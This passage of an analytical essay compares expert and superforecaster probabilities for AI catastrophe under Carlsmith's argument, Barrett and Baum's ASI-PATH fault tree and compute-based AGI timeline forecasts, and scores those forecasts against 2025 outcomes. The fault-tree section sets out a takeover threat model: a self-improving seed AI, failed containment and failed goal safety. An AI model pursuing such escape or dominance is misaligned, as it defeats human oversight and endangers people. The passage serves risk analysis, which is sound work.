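Some reviewers skipped or merged premises, so most of the reviewers' medians are based on ten or eleven answers. Multiplying the medians in a column doesn't give the median total. The reviewers' medians multiply to about 9%, three times their median total, while the superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median total.

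One way to find out how much the build condition contributes to the reviewers' disagreement is to let only that premise vary. If all twelve kept their own first premise but used Carlsmith's figures for the rest, their totals would run from 0.8% to 7.8%. If they instead used his 65% and kept their own later premises, the totals would run from 0.00002% to 59%. (This second range leaves out one reviewer whose later answers were incomplete.)

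The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total in that range. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. The first premise accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other ten totals, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the later premises account for the rest. When Thorstad's total is included, the first premise's share falls to less than 2%.

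Two reviewers reached the same total of 2% in opposite ways. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise only 10%, but his probabilities for the later premises multiply to 17%, about twice Carlsmith's figure. An anonymous software engineer gave the first premise 90%, but his or her probabilities for the later premises multiply to only 2.5%. If APS systems were known to be feasible, Wallace's answers would imply a 17% risk, while the engineer's total would hardly change. A reviewer with a low total can therefore still be very worried about what happens if the technology works.

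Wallace also suspected that developers won't be able to make APS systems until they understand how an AI's goals work. If so, whatever delays the systems would also make them safer, and the first and third premises aren't independent. Nate Soares, who put the total probability above 77%, expected governments and companies to respond so badly that people could fail at the technical problem even if it weren't very hard. On his view, more years would help only if somebody used them well.

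The superforecasters consider APS systems more likely than Carlsmith does, but a catastrophe less likely. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower total comes entirely from what they expect to happen after people deploy the systems. Part of the difference comes from the last premise, which is as much a moral question as a forecast, and good forecasters have no obvious advantage on it.

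Within the group, too, people who agreed about feasibility disagreed about risk. Five of the 21 gave the first premise a probability of exactly 90% when working alone. Four of them put the total risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 7.7% and 15%, and the fifth answered "20% or around 0%".

The superforecasters' combined total rose from 0.3% to 1% between the two rounds, even though their medians for the last three premises all fell. This may be because the participants had changed and medians can behave oddly, but it is still a reason not to put much weight on the exact 1%. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their view. He found most of their written arguments unpersuasive, and noted that superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future.

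The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the 80% they gave APS systems. Assuming AGI by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 2.4%, higher than the 1% risk of catastrophe they gave for APS systems by 2070. The stricter standard for AGI lowered the probability that it would be built, but the later deadline for the catastrophe, and perhaps the different wording, more than offset this.

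### A fault tree in place of a chain

Engineers who study nuclear power plants often start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply this method, the fault tree, to AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their model, ASI-PATH, a "seed AI" improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions:

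- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Nobody knows yet whether the first condition is true. If it is false, the probability of this kind of catastrophe is zero, regardless of the date or how much money developers have. Barrett and Baum mention disputes over whether self-improvement could ever produce superintelligence and whether humans can start the process.

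The second condition has an OR gate under it, so any one of several kinds of seed AI can satisfy it. One kind is AGI, and another is a specialist that is worse than humans at most things but good at programming and AI research. Others are based partly on the brain or copy it completely. The complete copy has its own AND gate because it requires scanning a brain, converting the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Since the specialist would be enough by itself, the build step can succeed without AGI.

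Carlsmith's 65% doesn't correspond exactly to any event in this tree, because "People create a seed AI" combines feasibility, affordability, incentives and the decision to go ahead, which he mostly keeps apart. The two models also treat the outcome differently. He gives a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of the analysis, that merely losing control to a superintelligence isn't one.

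A fault tree shows separately the alternatives that a chain of premises combines into one number. Suppose there are three independent routes to a seed AI, with chances of success of 50%, 30% and 10% (invented figures). The chance that at least one succeeds is 69%. If regulators blocked the most likely route, the chance would still be 37%. A chain that gives only the 69% can't show this effect.

The tree also includes possible interventions. Barrett and Baum suggest, for example, that review boards for risky research might work well against brain-based seed AI, which could need large dedicated projects, but less well against AI that emerges from existing networks. Carlsmith discusses many such details in his text but leaves them out when he reduces the argument to six percentages.

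For some parts of the problem, Barrett and Baum don't know whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. Developers could build safety into the seed AI before it starts improving itself, or correct its goals while it improves. If either measure is enough, both must fail for the goals to be unsafe. If both are necessary, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25% under the first assumption and 75% under the second. An analyst who considers the two assumptions equally likely would estimate 50%. More research on how often each measure fails wouldn't settle which assumption is right.

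Their account of containment is similarly ambiguous, apparently by accident. They say that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this with "and". Only "and" fits the rest of the model, because a system that never becomes superintelligent needs no further containment.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities. They consider many of the quantities highly uncertain and say that estimating them rigorously would take substantial research, which they leave for later. The number of estimates required helps explain this. One version of their tree has three approaches to making goals safe, five ways for each to fail, and two periods in which each failure could occur, so that part alone needs 30. Their caution avoids false precision, but it also prevents anyone from comparing the model's result with Carlsmith's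 5% or identifying which branch matters most. Carlsmith's rough numbers at least made it possible to see where his reviewers disagreed.

### A missing place for the cost of hardware

Neither model treats hardware cost as a separate factor in the build step. Carlsmith includes it under "financially feasible", and Barrett and Baum include it implicitly in the creation of a seed AI. Their companion chapter on risk management does use affordability and developers' finances as inputs to a separate model of when the technology arrives. That model could supply a probability for the build step, but this would be its only connection to their catastrophe model.

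ASI-PATH does not explicitly include hardware until the stage where the seed AI improves itself. The AI could use more chips, design better ones or write better software, and each of these could happen quickly or slowly. Barrett and Baum cite earlier work suggesting that a seed AI created sooner would improve more slowly, because it would have less powerful hardware and tools. Slower improvement would give people more opportunity to step in.

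The price of compute therefore affects at least two steps at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, there is a 90% chance that people build the system and a 60% chance that containment fails. If it is high, the chances are 40% and 20%. The probability that both things happen is 31%, whereas multiplying the average chances of each, 65% and 40%, gives only 26%.

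The error grows when new evidence arrives. If compute turns out to be cheap, an analyst who updates only the build step multiplies 90% by 40% and gets 36%. But cheap compute also makes containment harder, which raises the 40% to 60%, so the correct answer is 54%. Adding a node for the price of compute and connecting it to both steps would make this mistake much easier to notice.

Such a node should also record whether hardware or software was the last requirement met, since two worlds can reach the build condition in the same year with very different risks. If developers had the software in 2035 and were waiting for enough chips, the first system would use most of the available hardware and have little room to grow. If they had the chips but still needed the software, the first system could immediately spread across a large existing stock of chips. Faster chip production brings the date forward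 in the first case, but in the second it gives the system more hardware without changing the date.

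## How past assessments compare with what happened

Nobody can check a probability for 2070 until then, but many of these assessments use quantities that people can measure much sooner. Cotra's model, for instance, uses an estimate of the cost of the largest training run in 2025. A reviewer can compare each such estimate with the actual figure, then put that figure into the model and see how far the predicted date moves. This tests the part of the model that estimates when a developer can afford a given amount of compute, but not the assumption about how much compute AGI needs.

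Four sets of inputs are worth scoring in this way: Cotra's from 2020, her update of August 2022, Davidson's from 2023, and those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament was a 2022 forecasting contest with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks to humanity. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers into inputs for Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered the relevant questions.

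### The largest run of 2025

| | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | $1 billion, but less likely | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Superforecasters in 2022, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimates for Grok 4, 2025 | $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

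The sizes in the first three rows come from multiplying the other two columns. Cotra's 2020 figure for the size of the run was within about 25%. Her cost of $1 billion also looks right at rental prices, but it was a few times too high by Epoch AI's lower estimates, which are based on owning the hardware.

In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold. Hadshar quotes her three reasons: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful, big companies paid two to three times less than the list price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. With the midpoint of each range, these changes multiply to about 9.4. By the rental calculation for 2025, the update made the forecast less accurate, partly because chips in large runs seem to reach nearer a quarter of their peak speed than half.

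On another measure, though, the update was an improvement. Hadshar compared the forecasts with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate and found that Cotra's new figure was bound to end up closer than the superforecasters', because a dollar already bought more FLOP than the top of their 90% range. The two assessments probably differ because they count the FLOP a dollar buys in different ways. Using a chip's peak speed instead of a quarter of it changes the result by a factor of four, and whether the chip is rented or owned can change it further. In Cotra's model, a tenfold change in this input moves the forecast by less than three years, so it can't explain most of the shift in her median from 2050 to 2040.

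The superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 was much too low, and their 90% range went up only to $70 million. Hadshar notes that the record cost had already passed their median by 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Outsiders didn't know in October 2022 what OpenAI was spending on GPT-4, which partly excuses the error, but some of the forecasters' arguments were poor. Several teams applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and some relied on chip data so old that they predicted future prices above current ones.

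### How fast the inputs grew

| Growth per year | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.09 times | 2 to 3.5 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | Slow | 1.2 times | About 1.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | About 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times | 10 to 15 times |

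All three forecasts were too low in every row. The comparison is a little unfair because the measurements cover a few boom years, while Cotra's rates start in 2025 and most of the superforecasters' rates are averages up to 2050. Decades of slow growth could still bring the average down. But the superforecasters' rate for spending implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, and developers seem to have passed that figure about 25 years early.

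Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. The 3.6 is hard to reconcile with the inputs in the table. It may be a mistake, because the same post gives 3.6 as the actual growth of physical compute.

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra's assumptions implied that the largest training run by 2025 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP were equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹, nearly a hundred times more. The physical size of the run accounts for only a factor of 1.25 in that difference.

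Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She assumed slower progress than her source on image recognition had found, but this explains only about a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the rate the source found. Astral Codex Ten suggests that image recognition was by then an easy task with few large gains left, and that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks.

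Two critics had spotted the weakness before most of the data was available. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two numbers that Cotra had given little attention. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for its most important growth rates. With a wide distribution for algorithmic progress, it would have given more probability to early dates even if its central estimate had stayed the same.

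The size of Cotra's error is uncertain because the input that did most to make her forecast look wrong is the hardest to measure.

### How far the date moves

Cotra's distribution of training requirements passes 50% at around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If growth is constant after 2025, the largest run reaches that size in the year

2025 + log₁₀(3 × 10³⁴ ÷ effective FLOP in 2025) ÷ log₁₀(growth per year).

| Effective FLOP in 2025 | Growth of 2.35 times a year (Cotra) | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
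|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (Cotra) | 2045 | 2032 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ (estimated outcome) | 2040 | 2030 |

Cotra's own model reaches 50% a few years after 2045 because it also limits spending and algorithmic progress. With both corrections, the date is 2030. Applying the 10.7 to GPT-3 gives a lower starting point of 1.4 × 10²⁸, which would move the date to 2031.

Only five years of the fifteen-year difference between the 2045 and 2030 dates come from what had happened by 2025. The other ten come from assuming that the fast growth will continue, which shortages of chips, power or money could prevent. Someone who accepts the record up to 2025 but expects growth to fall back to Cotra's rate would expect a date of about 2040.

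Astral Codex Ten bases its account on John Crox's 2025 report card for Davidson's model, and says the model predicts AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox actually made two changes, and his results show the effect of each. He was forecasting AI that could perform all the tasks in the economy, whether or not it was in use.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
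| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Requirement lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

(The 2040 is for the model's standard settings. Davidson's median across thousands of simulations was 2043.)

Correcting the growth rates brings the date forward by five or six years, and lowering the requirement brings it forward by more. The 2030 date in Crox's summary is an average of three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. He built these scenarios outside the model and added a slowdown to two of them because he doubted that companies would keep raising their spending so fast unless AGI looked very close.

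Even so, Astral Codex Ten may be right that faster growth alone moves Cotra's date to about 2030, as the simple calculation above suggests. Davidson's requirement was more than thirty times her middle estimate, so the same correction gives his model a later date.

### What correct inputs leave open

Unlike his first change, which replaced forecasts with measurements, Crox's second change replaced one judgement with another. He estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, counted in terms of 2022 algorithms, and that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Starting at 2.5% leaves a little over five, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

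The 2.5% is a guess, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He had some evidence for it, including a METR test in which models of that period matched people given about four hours per task on research engineering. But no test result translates directly into a share of all research tasks. The six orders of magnitude are also an assumption. With 1% automation and a gap of eight orders, his requirement rises to 10³⁵ FLOP.

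In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic later claimed that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, which fits the scenario well if "led" means roughly what Crox means by "automate". His aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task in the economy by then, will almost certainly not come true, since OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

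Crox's central scenario also had developers training the models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. When a commenter suggested that this figure looked likely to be too low, Crox agreed. He noted that GPT-4.5's final training run had taken only about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, so individual runs might still cost what he expected. But he accepted that the model then can't be used to show that a company can afford a run, because the company's total bill is much larger than the cost of the run.

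If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10³⁴ effective FLOP in 2030, that will confirm the affordability part of the corrected forecast, but not that the model can transform the economy. Fast growth shortens the delay caused by underestimating the requirement. At 10.7 times a year, each extra order of magnitude delays the date by about one year, compared with 2.7 years at Cotra's rate. If growth slows sharply around 2030, an underestimate of two or three orders of magnitude will again mean a long delay.

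It is also too early to call Cotra's final date wrong. Astral Codex Ten judges it against current forecasts, and notes that she gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by today's median date. This shows that opinion has moved, apparently for good reasons. But AGI hasn't arrived, and a median around 2050 could still turn out to be closer to the actual date than 2030.

### The essay that gave 0.4%

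Few of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps have a deadline before 2043, but their hardware forecast can already be roughly checked. In 2023 they gave a 52% chance that computation per dollar would improve no more than about tenfold by 2043. Epoch AI puts the improvement since 2023 at 49% a year, or a little over threefold so far, which is halfway to tenfold in orders of magnitude. If that pace continued, the gain would reach tenfold in 2029 and nearly 3,000-fold by 2043, whereas they gave only an 8% chance to a gain of 1,000-fold or more.

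Their forecast therefore looks too pessimistic so far. But they expected chips to run into physical limits later, and three uneven years are weak evidence about the next seventeen. They also started from an optimistic figure, assuming that an H100 would do 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, about four times what it seems to do in large training runs.

Even if the correction made a 1,000-fold gain certain, their estimated chance of AGI running for under $25 an hour would rise only from 16% to 30%, and their final estimate from 0.4% to about 0.75%. Most of their doubt about cost comes from how much compute they think AGI needs, and measuring chip prices cannot correct that estimate.

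They also gave only a 40% chance that somebody would find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do. No human student could match the rise in FrontierMath scores over fourteen months, which is evidence against a general doubt that AI can learn quickly. But the scores tell us little about jobs with slow feedback, such as the swimming instructor in Sanders's example.

### Which way forecasters err

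The tournament's organisers have since scored the 38 of its 172 questions that resolved first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
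| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Largely the same advances in language models produced all four results, so the four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

The tournament also gives a reason to be careful with the superforecasters' long-range views. Hadshar calculated that their inputs moved the median date in Cotra's model from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow so slowly. Spending has since grown much faster than they forecast, so the 2090 date has little support. But the superforecasters never relied on Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave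 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15%. They also gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

The same people were too optimistic about other technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the experts expected 60 times as much. So the errors about AI don't reflect a general habit of underrating new technology, and a forecaster can't correct for them just by making every predicted date earlier.

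Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favored the rule. The rule would have improved forecasts of training costs. Some forecasters believed the largest training run cost about $10 million in late 2022, and one analysis at the time suggested that the cost was doubling every six months. Extending that trend would have given about $200 million for the end of 2024, which is half the estimated cost of GPT-4.5 and nearly six times the superforecasters' median forecast.

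Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked participants to predict 2025 scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, and found the median forecast mostly accurate. Many of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by about 2040. Their accuracy over a year supports their view of the current trend, but is weak evidence about whether the trend will lead to AGI by then.

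Other forecasts have expected progress too soon. Moravec's projection of strong AI by about 2010 was wrong, and so were most of the predictions about self-driving cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected. Expected dates for AGI have also sometimes moved later. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, had fallen from fifty years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system.

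If the chance of AGI were the same every year, the median date would move one year later for each year that passed without it. That would account for about a year of the shift. The rest suggests that some forecasters became more doubtful, or that different people were forecasting, during a year when AI systems improved quickly on almost every benchmark.
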